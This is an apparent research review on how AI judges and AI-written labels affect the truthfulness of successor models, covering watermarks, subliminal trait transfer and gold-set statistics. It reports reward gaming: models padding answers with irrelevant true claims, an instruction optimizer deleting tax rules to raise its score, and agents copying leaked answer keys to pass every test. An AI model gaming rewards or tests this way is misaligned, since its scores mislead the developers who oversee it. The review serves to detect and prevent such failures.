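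Pham and colleagues' fix gives credit to a sentence only if the model wrote it itself, the passages support it, and it adds something beyond the question. It compares individual sentences rather than whole answers, so an empty sentence can't benefit from good ones around it. Measured by agreement with the passages, this reduced the error rate of the models' own sentences by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported ones by 46% across four models and five datasets.

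If a reward gives credit for true but irrelevant claims, a model can increase its score by padding its answers with them. Amatya and colleagues found such claims in roughly two fifths of the long answers from the untrained model and from each method that produced long answers. FactGRPO's reward rose with the number of these claims. The reward also includes a judge's score for relevance, but this had too little weight to stop the padding.

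### Answers that look well sourced

Judging relevance and overall quality usually requires reading the whole answer, and a judge that does so can mistake the appearance of sourcing for evidence. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) gave judges pairs of answers with the same content, one of which had source labels and evidence blocks, so the correct verdict was a tie. GPT-5.5 picked the formatted answer 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Extra length did not explain the preference. Labels that only named a source had one of the strongest effects.

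Strict instructions to ignore citations removed this bias but also left the judges unable to recognize moderate differences in how well answers were supported. In pairs where the plain answer gave a more complete chain of evidence, GPT-5.5 originally picked it every time. Under the strictest instructions, it did so only 2% of the time and called nearly all the other pairs ties. The judges could still tell clearly right answers from wrong ones.

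A two-step procedure worked better. A model first rewrote each answer as a plain record of its conclusion, reasoning and missing support, then a judge compared the records. The three judges picked the better-supported answer 97% to 100% of the time, but the procedure cost more than five times as much as a single judgment.

These experiments measured label quality, but the team did not train a successor model on the labels. If a judge's preference for source labels enters the reward, a successor could get a higher reward by adding source labels to unsupported claims. Checking each claim separately against the retrieved text reduces this incentive.

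### What documents cannot settle

If the retrieved pages are wrong, the judge will reward the error and may penalize a correct answer. This is especially likely when many pages repeat the same mistake.

If a model correctly reports a finding that nobody has published, a reward that requires supporting documents will penalize it. A reward that penalizes only contradictions will accept the finding, but it will also accept made-up claims on the same subject. If the finding overturns an accepted view, even this reward will penalize it, because it contradicts published documents.

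Documents also can't show why a model gave an answer. Ren, Qiao and colleagues check the facts in a model's written reasoning, as do Li and Ng, but a model can write accurate reasoning that had no influence on its conclusion. In a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, checking every step improved results on questions about supplied documents but worsened them on other long answers, possibly because the judge treated tentative steps, or steps the model later corrected, as false claims.

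Statements a model makes about itself are even harder to check. A developer may be able to verify "I checked the official records" with activity logs, but can't use a web page to confirm "I am not sure" or "I believe this is true". A model that has learned a different date but gives the true one only to agree with the user would still earn the full reward.

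## Does knowing which model produced the data protect its successor?

A developer may be able to find out which model produced a label even when no document can settle whether the label is right. Knowing the source helps once the developer learns something about that model, for example that one version of a judge model approves outdated drug doses, though it doesn't affect whether the label is true.

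Suppose this judge produced 40,000 of a million labels, and 4,000 of its labels are wrong. A developer who knows which labels came from it can discard or redo all 40,000, including errors that no reviewer would recognize by reading them. Without that information, the developer has to search all million labels for wrong doses that look normal.

### Three ways to trace data

Developers can find out where data came from with three quite different tools:

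- Records. The labeling software stores the source of each label when it creates it. This costs little at the time, but a missing record can be impossible to reconstruct later.
- Text watermarks. The model leaves a statistical pattern in its choice of words, which a program with the right key can detect. The pattern travels with the text, so it can help when someone else produced the data or the records are gone.
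- Tests on the trained model. An auditor looks for traces of a labeler in the answers of a model that may have learned from it. This comes too late to protect that model, but it can help a developer decide whether to use the model as a judge.

A useful record includes the labeler's name, the exact version of the model, its full instructions and rubric, and any documents it consulted. Even the wording of the instructions can matter. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found a case in which a judge's effect on the model it trained disappeared when they reworded one sentence of the judge's instructions without changing its meaning.

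### What to do with a suspect labeler's data

The simplest response is to remove the data. In the example above, this throws away 36,000 correct labels along with the 4,000 wrong ones, which may be acceptable unless the judge was the main source of labels on some subject.

Giving the suspect labels less weight keeps some of their value, but the reduction may have to be drastic. Take the earlier case in which careful labels make up 20% of the comparisons on certain prompts and favor the truth 90% of the time, while the other 80% favor it only 10% of the time. If each suspect label counts w times as much as a careful one, the combined preference for the truth is

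(0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × w × 0.10) / (0.20 + 0.80 × w)

This reaches 50% only when w falls to 0.25. At half weight, the successor would still learn to prefer the false answer.

Relabeling keeps the prompts and answers but requires 40,000 new judgments from people or a better judge model. Finally, the developer can choose an unrelated labeler for the next round, which also avoids the bias of judge models toward models trained on a related model's outputs.

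None of the experiments described here shows that knowing which model produced the data made a successor more truthful. They measure whether a trace is detectable, how far a habit or preference moved, or how well a model handled an artificial task. A direct test would be to train one successor on all the labels and another on all except those from a known bad labeler, then compare how often their statements are true.

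### How a watermark gets into another model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and often several would work equally well. In 2023, Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a method that uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to select a random portion of the vocabulary, called the "green list". The software then makes the model more likely to choose a token from that list. Readers see nothing unusual because the list changes at every step, but someone with the key can rebuild each list and count the green tokens.

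If each list contains a quarter of the vocabulary, 200 tokens of ordinary text will include about 50 green ones, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 6. A passage with 80 green tokens is almost certainly watermarked, since ordinary text would contain that many in only about two passages per million.

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when another model trains on watermarked text. Training teaches a model which tokens tend to follow which, so it picks up a weak preference for the green tokens in contexts it has seen. If 26% of the tokens it generates are green instead of 25%, a 200-token passage contains only two extra, far too few to notice. But 100,000 tokens contain 1,000 extra, which puts the count more than seven standard deviations above the expected number.

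The team had Llama-2-chat-7B generate roughly 14 million tokens of instructions and answers, then fine-tuned the older Llama-1-7B on several mixtures of watermarked and ordinary text. Even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked, they could detect its effect on Llama-1-7B with a p-value below 0.00001. A model not trained on watermarked text would produce a result this strong less than once in 100,000 tests.

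This kind of test is stronger when the provider has kept everything it generated for a customer, because it can concentrate on the token sequences in those logs. If the text was watermarked, the provider can also run a test without logs, even if it sees only the other model's written answers. For text without a watermark, Sander and colleagues had a reliable test only when the provider had both the logs and direct access to the other model's probabilities.

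A positive result shows that a model learned from a certain source. It doesn't show which claims it learned, or whether they were false.

### Which text has a watermark in late 2026?

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark artificially generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), systems that entered the market on or after August 2, 2026 had to comply from that date, and older systems had to comply by December 2. Another law firm, Cobalt, notes that a more detailed code of practice on marking is voluntary.

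Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) reports around 190 signatories to that code, including Anthropic. Claude's watermark is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. It uses the key and the preceding words to settle choices that a random number would otherwise settle, rather than favoring a green list. United Nations University, citing industry coverage, reports that Google uses SynthID across text, photos, audio and video.

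By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 Claude models with text watermarks. The watermarks apply worldwide and to text that developers get through the API, so they should be present in much of the training text that Claude now produces. For six of the older models, however, the watermark may be unreliable when developers change the settings that control randomness, which they often do to get more varied candidate answers.

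Watermarking is poorly suited to AI labels. A watermark needs many places where the model could choose among several suitable words, and Anthropic acknowledges that it works badly on short samples and is sparser in factual passages and code. A verdict such as "B" or "7 out of 10" contains almost nothing to detect. If the judge also writes a long explanation, that text may contain a watermark, but developers often keep only the score.

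Filtering by watermark can also remove the wrong data. A reference answer that a human expert wrote and Claude translated would have a full watermark, because Claude chose every word of the translation, even though the facts came from the expert. Text without a detectable watermark may still come from another company's model, or from Claude after heavy rewriting.

A developer who buys a dataset also may not be able to test it, because Claude's text detector is in private preview. The preview is open to groups such as regulators, journalists and independent researchers, and to some companies that must check marks on their own Claude output.

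### Scores can leave a trace too

A judge can leave a detectable trace even if the successor never sees a word that the judge wrote. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Radioactive Feedback*, showed this by hiding a pattern in the scores:

1. The provider of the scores picks some features that vary between good answers, such as single or double quotation marks in code, or two ways to solve a geometry problem. It secretly chooses one side of each as the preferred one.
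2. The student, meaning the model in training, writes several answers to a prompt. The judge first scores each answer from 0 to 100 in the usual way.
3. If an answer scores at least 60, the judge adds 5 points for the preferred side or subtracts 5 for the other. The student's developer receives only the final score.
4. After training, an auditor gives the student new problems and counts how often its correct answers show the preferred features.

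Standard GRPO can magnify even a five-point shift in the judge's scores, because it divides the differences between scores for the same prompt by their spread. If eight answers all deserve an 80, and half of them have the feature the judge prefers, the judge gives those four 85 and the other four 75. After the division, training treats this gap the same as one between 100 and 0.

With a single marked feature, the share of correct answers on the preferred side was 6.0 to 64.9 percentage points higher than in students trained on ordinary scores from the same judge. The largest increase was in a Llama model on math word problems, with a Qwen model as the judge. When the team marked four features at once, the increase was 7.6 to 15.4 points across all nine combinations of student and judge, including several with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the judge.

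The audit compared each suspect model with 100 models of the same family trained without the mark. It detected all eight marked models and raised no false alarms on 40 models from other families. The trace mostly survived ordinary further training, but training aimed directly against the mark largely removed it, reducing an effect of about 15 points to 1.8.

A developer can therefore trace feedback, at least if the feedback's provider planned for it. The auditor must know which preferences to look for and have a set of comparison models. An accidental preference that nobody has recorded is much harder to find.

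The same experiment shows how easily a judge's preferences pass to a successor. A judge that habitually gives confident answers five extra points would apply the same kind of adjustment, though nobody chose it. Accuracy tests might not reveal the problem, because in the single-feature runs the mark changed task accuracy by −0.3 to +2.1 points, even where a habit moved by 65 points. However, Li and colleagues used harmless habits and did not test whether a preference for a false claim would spread as easily.

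### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The habits in that study are visible to anyone who knows where to look. In subliminal learning, a trait passes from one model to another through data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, summarize the original experiments, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025:

1. The researchers gave a model, the teacher, the instruction "You love owls. Owls are your favorite animal."
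2. The teacher continued sequences of numbers.
3. The researchers filtered out any response that referred to the trait.
4. They fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining numbers, without the instruction.
5. They asked the student for its favorite animal.

The student named owls 48 percentage points more often than before. Misbehavior also transferred when the teacher was a model that researchers had trained to misbehave, even after the team removed numbers with negative associations from the teacher's number sequences.

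The leading explanation depends on the two models starting as the same network. An instruction about owls slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks, because of accidental connections inside the network. A student with the same connections can learn to reproduce those numbers by moving toward the state that the instruction caused, and so it also picks up the preference for owls. In a different network, the same numbers are accidentally connected to other things.

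In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested whether the numbers reflected meaningful associations, such as nine with a cat's nine lives, by adding random noise to the weights of a model before using it as both teacher and student. If they did, the noise should have weakened the effect. Instead, the effect became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model.

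A student model may acquire a slightly different trait from its teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) tested preferences for cities, animals and colors in five open models, with teacher and student always starting from the same model. In 75% of 900 comparisons, some other trait, often a similar one, gained more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that favored emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than that of "emerald". An auditor who tests a successor only for its teacher's exact trait could therefore miss much of the effect.

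Gisler and colleagues tested whether ordinary sentences can carry a trait as well as numbers can. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student. They instructed the teacher to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects. A second model checked that the paraphrases kept the original meaning, and the team discarded any that mentioned the animal. They then compared a student trained on the remaining paraphrases with one trained on paraphrases from a teacher without the instruction.

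| Teacher's animal | Increase, unrelated sentences | Increase, sentences hostile to the animal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dolphin | 19.1 points | 18.1 points |
| Eagle | 11.1 points | 12.8 points |
| Owl | 3.6 points (could be chance) | Not tested |
| Elephant | 2.6 points | Not tested |
| Wolf | 2.1 points | Not tested |

In the most surprising result, shown in the last column, a teacher told to love dolphins paraphrased sentences such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures", and the student trained on the paraphrases still came to prefer dolphins. The researchers found softened or reversed meanings in fewer than 0.5% of the samples they checked, though only AI models rated the paraphrases systematically, so subtle changes in tone may have been missed. Reading such data is unlikely to reveal the problem, but a record of which model wrote it would at least identify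 the teacher to test.

### Is the effect an artifact?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning depends on a popular shortcut for fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the model's original weights W₀ unchanged and learns a small addition to them:

W = W₀ + (α / r) × B × A

Here B is a tall, narrow matrix with r columns, A is a short, wide one with r rows, and α sets the strength of the addition. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA of rank r = 8 trains about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

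The researchers trained a Qwen student at different ranks on number sequences from a teacher that favored wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 1% at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The peak came at a different rank for other animals, and the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. They suggest that at certain ranks, the student can match the teacher's numbers only through a solution that also changes its animal preferences.

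The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. At rank 32, the 50% figure came from a test that used the training system prompt, which identifies the model as Qwen. With no system prompt, the figure fell to 13%.

These results make subliminal learning look much more fragile than the original experiments suggested. It is still relevant because many developers use LoRA, and a company may well train and deploy a model with the same system prompt. Nief and colleagues tested only open models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the paraphrase results depend on LoRA. The experiments also used text that a teacher model wrote, whereas an AI label is a judgment of someone else's text.

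### Can a judge pass on a hidden trait?

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, reversed the original design. A neutral Qwen model wrote five number sequences for each prompt, and another copy, instructed to love a certain animal, acted as the judge and supplied the preference labels. Training on these labels made the student favor the judge's animal more, and training on reversed labels made it favor that animal less. The effect was clearest for cats and lions and weakest for pandas.

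This setup exaggerates the hidden signal. The label depended on how much more probable a sequence was under the animal instruction than under a neutral one, which canceled out nearly everything else a judge responds to.

Kim and Choi therefore used the judge's whole score. Their students, a Llama model with one billion parameters and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion, wrote lists of numbers or invented words. The judge was usually the student's starting model with a preference for one animal, and the reward was the probability the judge gave to the student's list. Kim and Choi trained a second student with a judge that preferred a different animal and compared the two students.

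For the first training step, they derived a simple approximation:

change in preference ≈ learning rate × Σ (standardized score × k)

For each list, k measures how much more likely the student is to write that list after moving toward the trait. Suppose one list has a k of 0.2 and another a k of −0.1. If the judge scores them +1 and −1, multiplying each score by its k and adding the results gives 0.3, and the student moves toward the trait. If another judge with the same preference reverses the scores, the sum is −0.3 and the student moves away from it. A judge's preference therefore passes to the student only if the judge tends to give higher scores to lists with higher k.

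The trait passed to the student in 17 of 48 settings, two of which were unusable. The effects were small. The relative likelihood of the two animals typically shifted by about 7%, and the students' actual answers changed in only two settings.

The team also tried judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers. The Qwen student's descriptions of itself became ruder or harsher in some settings, but its implied choices moved by at most one percentage point. In two of the twelve settings, the student ended up further from the judge's preference.

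Most real judges give a score or verdict according to a rubric and do not report how probable a text is, so a hidden trait may be weaker in their labels. None of these studies tested whether a factual belief or a tendency to lie could pass through a judge's scores on unrelated text.

### Does a labeler from another family help?

When Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges from the other model family, none of the 46 usable settings showed a detectable effect. Larger judges, with eight billion parameters, also had no detectable effect in 16 further tests, even when they came from the student's own family. These judges still had the animal preference, but it led them to favor different lists, so it no longer pushed the student in a consistent direction.

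The exact starting model therefore seems to matter more for hidden traits than the company does. This is a reason for caution about systems like DeepSeek's, in which the model being trained also judges its own outputs. It is also a reason to record each labeler's base model, because two products with different names can share one.

An unrelated labeler offers much less protection when the judge can recognize the feature it prefers:

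| What passes to the student | Same starting model | Different family |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden trait, through a teacher's text | Up to 48 points or more | Mixed results |
| Hidden trait, through a judge's scores | 17 of 48 settings, small shifts | Not detected |
| Recognizable habit, through a judge's scores | Not tested | Up to 64.9 points |

A factual error belongs in the last row. If a judge has the wrong opening year for a bridge, say 1923, it will reward answers with that year whichever model wrote them, and the student can learn the error from its own rewarded answers. A judge from another family helps only if it can identify the right year, and in Kohli's tests, errors were nearly as correlated between judges from different families as between judges from the same family.

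Choosing an unrelated labeler is still sensible because it may block hidden traits with little downside. But a developer shouldn't accept a much less accurate judge for this reason alone. The hidden effects of judges' scores have been small so far, while an inaccurate judge directly rewards false answers.

### Counting sources instead of reports

Provenance can also help a model weigh evidence. Ten web pages may repeat one press release, and several AI labels may trace back to one mistaken model. A model that treats each as independent confirmation will become too confident.

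Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained small models to avoid this mistake. Each problem was a yes-or-no question, such as whether a valve is open, with reports from several sources. The prompt included each source's past record and whether each report was a new observation or a repeat of an earlier one.

The correct probability follows from Bayes' rule. If a source has been right c times and wrong w times, and "yes" and "no" were equally likely beforehand, one report of "yes" gives odds of

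(c + 1) / (w + 1)

If a source has given eight right answers and two wrong ones, the odds that its report is right are 9 to 3, a probability of 75%. If two other reports only repeat this one, the probability stays at 75%. A model that treats them as independent reports from equally reliable sources raises the odds to 27 to 1 and assigns a probability of 96%.

The researchers trained one version of each model only on the correct probabilities for individual problems. They also trained the other version on matched sets of problems, penalizing any change in its answer when a report added no new evidence and rewarding the correct change when a new observation arrived.

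They then added eight reports in a row that relayed the same evidence. The first version of Qwen3-4B drifted by an average of 1.01 in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), enough to move a 75% probability to 89%. The second version drifted by only 0.09, enough to move it to 77%. Across Qwen3-4B and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, the extra training reduced the drift by 89% to 91%. The models' errors in responding to new evidence also fell, by 41% to 44%, so they had not simply learned to ignore new reports.

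This result concerns the accuracy of a model's confidence on an artificial task, not its truthfulness in general. The second version also saw more variants of each problem during training, which may explain part of its advantage. Most importantly, the prompts always identified the copies correctly. On the open web, and in training data that has passed through several models, someone would first have to work out which reports share a source.

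## Can a held-out set of human-verified answers show that a successor is less truthful?

Audits, panels, automatic checks and source records all let some bad labels through, so a developer also needs to test whether the successor is less truthful than the old model. The standard tool is a gold set, a collection of questions and human-verified answers that the developer keeps out of training. The developer gives both models the questions and compares their scores. This measures the damage, but it protects users only if the developer responds to a bad result by canceling the release, returning to an earlier version or changing the training data.

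*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system with a rule of this kind. One AI model repeatedly rewrites another model's instructions to raise its score on tasks such as contract review, without changing the model itself. The system keeps a rewrite only if the pass rate does not fall. Over about fifty rounds, it reversed six rewrites that had lowered the pass rate, including one that had cut it from 88.9% to 33.3%. A drop that large is obvious, but bad labels may well cause much smaller ones.

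### How many items does it take?

If a model's true accuracy is p, its score on n random items has a standard error of √(p(1 − p) / n). At 90% accuracy and 1,000 items, that is 0.95 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about ±1.9 points.

Comparing two models is harder because both scores are uncertain. Suppose each model answers its own random sample, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d at the usual 5% significance level. Each sample then needs about

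n = 7.85 × 2p(1 − p) / d²

items. For a one-point drop from 90%, this comes to about 14,000 items per model.

Giving both models the same items usually takes far fewer. With separate samples, one model may happen to get harder questions, but with shared items neither has that disadvantage. Items that both models get right, or both get wrong, add nothing to the difference between their scores. If D is the share of items on which exactly one model is right,

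n = 7.85 × (D − d²) / d²

| Items on which exactly one model is right | Shared items needed to detect a one-point drop |
| --- | --- |
| 3% | 2,300 |
| 5% | 3,900 |
| 10% | 7,800 |
| 19% (unrelated errors) | 14,700 |

A successor that starts from the old model will probably give many of the same answers, so the upper rows are more realistic. The developer can use McNemar's test, which counts only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose both models answer the same 1,000 items, and 40 are answered correctly only by the old model and 20 only by the successor. If the models were equally accurate, a split this uneven would occur in about 1% of tests. If each model answered a different sample of 1,000 items, the same two-point gap in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

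If a developer releases every successor whose score isn't significantly lower, a test with 1,000 shared items will catch a true one-point drop only about 29% of the time, assuming D is 5%. A safer rule is to release a successor only if the 95% interval rules out a drop of more than one point. With only 1,000 items, even an equally accurate successor would usually fail that requirement, so the developer needs a larger set.

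A gold set that targets one subject can be much smaller. Suppose bad labels reduce accuracy from 90% to 70% on a subject that makes up 5% of all questions. The overall score falls by only one point, but about 60 questions per model on that subject are enough to detect the problem. However, it is hard to know which subject to test. A developer who tests 20 subjects at the 5% significance level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing has changed, so a bad result on one subject calls for a second test with new questions.

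### When the gold answers are wrong

All these calculations assume the gold answers are correct. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) rechecked two datasets that researchers use to test whether models can translate English sentences into logical formulas. Two reviewers trained in logic found that the reference formula was wrong for 42.5% of 275 FOLIO items and 42% of 100 MALLS items.

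With corrected references, three models' scores rose by 11 to 23 points. On FOLIO, the strongest model, Gemma 4, rose from 50.9% to 74.2%, and the weakest, a Qwen3 model, rose from 47.5% to 58.5%. The errors had therefore made a gap of nearly 16 points look like a gap of about three. The reviewers also corrected the lists of symbols that the models had to use, which may account for some of the gains.

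Logical formulas are easy to get wrong, so 42% is not a good estimate for gold sets in general. In a third dataset, where course instructors had validated the formulas with an automatic tool, the reviewers found no errors in 213 items.

Random mistakes in the gold answers mostly make differences between models look smaller, but mistakes that match those in the training labels can reverse the result. Suppose 50 of 1,000 two-choice questions have false gold answers, and the successor has learned the same 50 falsehoods from its labeler and repeats most of them.

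| | Old model | Successor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True answers, 950 items with correct gold answers | 855 | 855 |
| True answers, 50 items with false gold answers | 45 | 5 |
| Real accuracy | 90% | 86% |
| Measured accuracy | 86% | 90% |

Wahi saw wrong gold labels make an AI agent worse at its job. A faulty data pipeline had marked some contract clauses as compliant when human reviewers had marked them as violations. The agent lost points for correctly flagging missing tax clauses. The model optimizing the agent's instructions then deleted the tax rules, which raised the score.

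### When a model writes the gold answers

A gold set can turn into a set of AI labels if human answers are too expensive. Wahi reports that senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 directories in a benchmark of code quality. Wahi's project then tuned an AI model until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, on a five-point scale, and used it to score the other 39. On those 39, a judge that agrees with the reference is agreeing with another model. If the two share a bias, such as leniency toward tidy but faulty code, the benchmark will reward it.

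Using only the 15 human-scored directories would avoid this, but they are too few for a precise estimate. A judge that agrees with people on 12 of 15 could have a true agreement rate anywhere from about 52% to 96%.

MALLS has a similar history. GPT-4 generated the dataset, and the dataset's developers reserved 1,000 human-checked items as a test set. Brunello and colleagues took their 100 items from that set. Saying that people checked the answers is therefore not enough. A developer should record who or what produced each gold answer and report results on the human-written ones separately.

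Models can still help people find mistakes in a gold set. Brunello and colleagues had a model flag suspicious formulas, and people reviewed those first. They had to review fewer than 20% of the items to bring the share of correct references to 90%, compared with more than 76% without guidance. But this method is likely to miss mistakes that the flagging model also makes, and a gold set with 10% errors is still a poor way to detect a one-point drop.

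### Guessing the answer from its style

A gold set with no factual errors can still measure the wrong thing if its true and false answers differ in style. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) tested this on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The current version of TruthfulQA pairs one true answer with one false answer for each of 790 questions.

The researchers trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers, which cover negation, hedging, length and vocabulary. They gave it neither the questions nor any information about the subject, but it correctly labeled 68.9% of the answers as true or false. The number of negations was the most useful feature, because the true answer to a question about a misconception often begins with something like "No". According to Namjoo and colleagues, a language model that another team fine-tuned on the answers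 alone reached 83%.

Other benchmarks have the same problem. In HaluEval QA, false answers average 11.2 words and true ones 2.3. Given one random answer of each kind, the six features rank the true one higher 97.3% of the time. Li and Ng reported a large gain on this test, but some of it could reflect a preference for short answers.

Namjoo and colleagues repeatedly removed the TruthfulQA pairs that most reinforced the stylistic differences, until 476 were left. The classifier's accuracy on these was 52.2%, close to chance. Fourteen models ranked in much the same order on the smaller set as on the full one, with a correlation of 0.915. But the smaller set has about 29% more sampling error and may contain cues that the six features don't cover.

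The researchers then trained nine other classifiers to predict truth from a language model's internal representation of an answer, once on the full set of original pairs and once on the cleaned set. They tested them on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the style of a true one. The classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B was right 26.7% of the time with the full set and 45.0% with the cleaned set. Five of the nine improved significantly. On 131 pairs with natural wording, cleaning made no significant difference for any of the nine. A successor whose labels reward cautious, negative phrasing could therefore score higher on the original test without learning to recognize falsehoods.

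### Leaked answers

A successor may also do well because it has already seen the answers. Public benchmarks are on the web, and developers collect training data from the web. Suppose a successor has memorized 10% of the gold answers and is right on 89% of the other questions. Its score is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.89 = 90.1%

If the old model scored 90% without any leak, the successor's one-point drop is invisible.

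Wahi reports a leak during testing rather than training, which shows how large the effect can be. In a contract-analysis test, AI agents could read files left in their workspace from earlier runs, including the expected answers. They copied the answers and passed all 47 cases. In a clean workspace without tools, the pass rate was 68.1%.

A mistake in the gold set exposed the cheating. One reference answer required the agent to report a single period as a fatal violation. No honest analysis would produce that answer, but the cheating agents gave it. Wahi now plants impossible cases like this and treats a perfect score as a warning. The same method should help with training data. If a successor's answers to several planted questions match reference answers that were made wrong on purpose, it has probably seen the answer key.

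### Using the same gold set many times

A gold set can overstate a model's accuracy even if no answers leak, because developers may use it to choose which version to release. During training, they save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, and often release the one with the best score. If 20 checkpoints were all 90% accurate and their errors were unrelated, the best score on 1,000 items would average about 91.8% by luck alone. Checkpoints from the same run make many of the same errors, so the real inflation is smaller, but it can still hide a one-point drop in accuracy.

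The problem gets worse when earlier scores influence what the developer tries next, which is called adaptive overfitting. In an extreme example, a developer has a gold set of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and makes 100 sets of random guesses. The developer scores each set, reverses every answer in those that score below 50%, and combines all 100 by majority vote. The combined guesses will be right on about 60% of the gold set but only 50% of new questions, a false gain of 10 points that comes entirely from using the scores. A developer who repeatedly adjusts the data mixture or the judge's prompt after looking at the gold score does the same thing in a milder form.

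Wahi's attempts to tune a judge for the code-quality benchmark are an example of this. The judge reached 80% agreement with the reference scores on a subset of 15 directories, but only 51.9% on all 54. Part of the gap may instead be because most of the 54 have references made by a model.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a remedy called the reusable holdout. The developer has one set to examine freely, here called the practice set, and can reach the gold set only through a program:

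1. The developer submits a question, such as "How accurate is this checkpoint?"
2. The program calculates the average score on both sets and compares the gap with a threshold, such as one percentage point, plus some random noise.
3. If the gap is smaller, the program returns the practice score. The developer learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
4. If the gap is larger, the program returns the gold score with random noise added, and deducts one unit from a fixed budget.
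5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The noise prevents the developer from learning much about any single gold item, so later choices cannot depend heavily on chance features of the set. Dwork and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the answers stay close to the true averages. The number of questions the program can answer grows exponentially with the size of the gold set, as long as the number of large gaps grows no faster than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats this cap on large gaps as a limitation and offers an alternative for confirming a wider range of hypotheses.

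For language models, the practice set should also consist of human-verified questions outside the training data. If the successor had trained on the practice set, its practice score would usually be much higher than its gold score, and nearly every query would use up some of the budget. A one-point threshold also lets overfitting of about one point go unreported. A simpler option is to use one gold set for everyday decisions and keep a second one sealed until the final release decision.

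### Checking a judge against gold items

A small gold set can also show how far to trust an AI judge on a much larger set of answers. People label some of the successor's answers as right or wrong, and the judge labels the same ones. Let t be the share of wrong answers that the judge flags, and f the share of right answers that it flags by mistake. If the successor is wrong at a rate of α, the judge should flag a share of

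α′ = f + (t − f) × α

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn this into a test of whether a model's error rate is below a limit α. The model passes only if the judge flags less than α′ minus a safety margin:

margin = 1.645 × √( α′(1 − α′)/N + α² × t(1 − t)/n₁ + (1 − α)² × f(1 − f)/n₀ )

N is the number of answers that only the judge has labeled, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of wrong and right answers in the gold set. The last two terms allow for uncertainty about the judge's error rates. With this margin, a model at the limit passes about 5% of the time, though the approximation is less reliable for very small gold sets and rare errors.

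Suppose the limit is 10%, and the developer has 100,000 AI labels and 1,000 human-labeled answers, about 100 of which are wrong. The last column below is the true error rate at which a model has an even chance of passing. A figure closer to 10% means fewer acceptable models fail.

| Evidence | Judge must flag less than | Even chance of passing at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human labels only | – | 8.4% |
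| Judge flags 80% of wrong answers, 5% of right ones | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| Judge flags 90% of wrong answers, 2% of right ones | 9.9% | 9.0% |

Using the weaker judge's 100,000 labels is slightly worse than leaving them out here, because 1,000 human labels can't measure the judge's mistakes precisely enough. Feng and colleagues derived the exact condition under which a judge helps and confirmed the general pattern on datasets of toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe answers, but they did not test factual accuracy. In their experiments, prediction-powered inference, which subtracts a judge's measured bias, usually detected acceptable models more often than their own method did, but their method has the advantage of showing what kind of mistakes the judge makes.

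A developer who compares several judges and picks the best one needs a separate set of human-verified answers for that choice. Otherwise the chosen judge's error rates will look too low, and unsafe models will pass too often. The human labels should also cover the successor's own answers, since training against a judge can make the judge's verdicts less reliable.

Choosing the gold items carefully can reduce the number of human labels needed. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) draws 20 random subsets of items and picks the one on which the judge's agreement with other AI models is closest to its agreement with them on the full set. People then label only that subset. Estimates of how well a judge's scores correlate with human ratings had an average error 18.7% lower than with random selection, and the method needed 32.5% fewer human labels. The method gives up the guarantee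 of an unbiased estimate, so it seems better for a quick check of a judge than for a release decision.

### From accuracy to honesty

All of these gold sets measure whether a model gives or recognizes correct answers. Honesty needs a different kind of test, such as MASK, the benchmark by Ren and colleagues that checks whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Scale Labs' *MASK* page explains the procedure for most items:

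1. The model answers a neutral question about a fact three times, for example whether a zoo has living woolly mammoths.
2. If the three answers match, it also answers two related questions. If those fit the first answer, the test treats it as the model's belief.
3. The model answers a prompt that gives it a reason to lie.
4. An AI judge extracts the model's claim from each response, and a program compares them.

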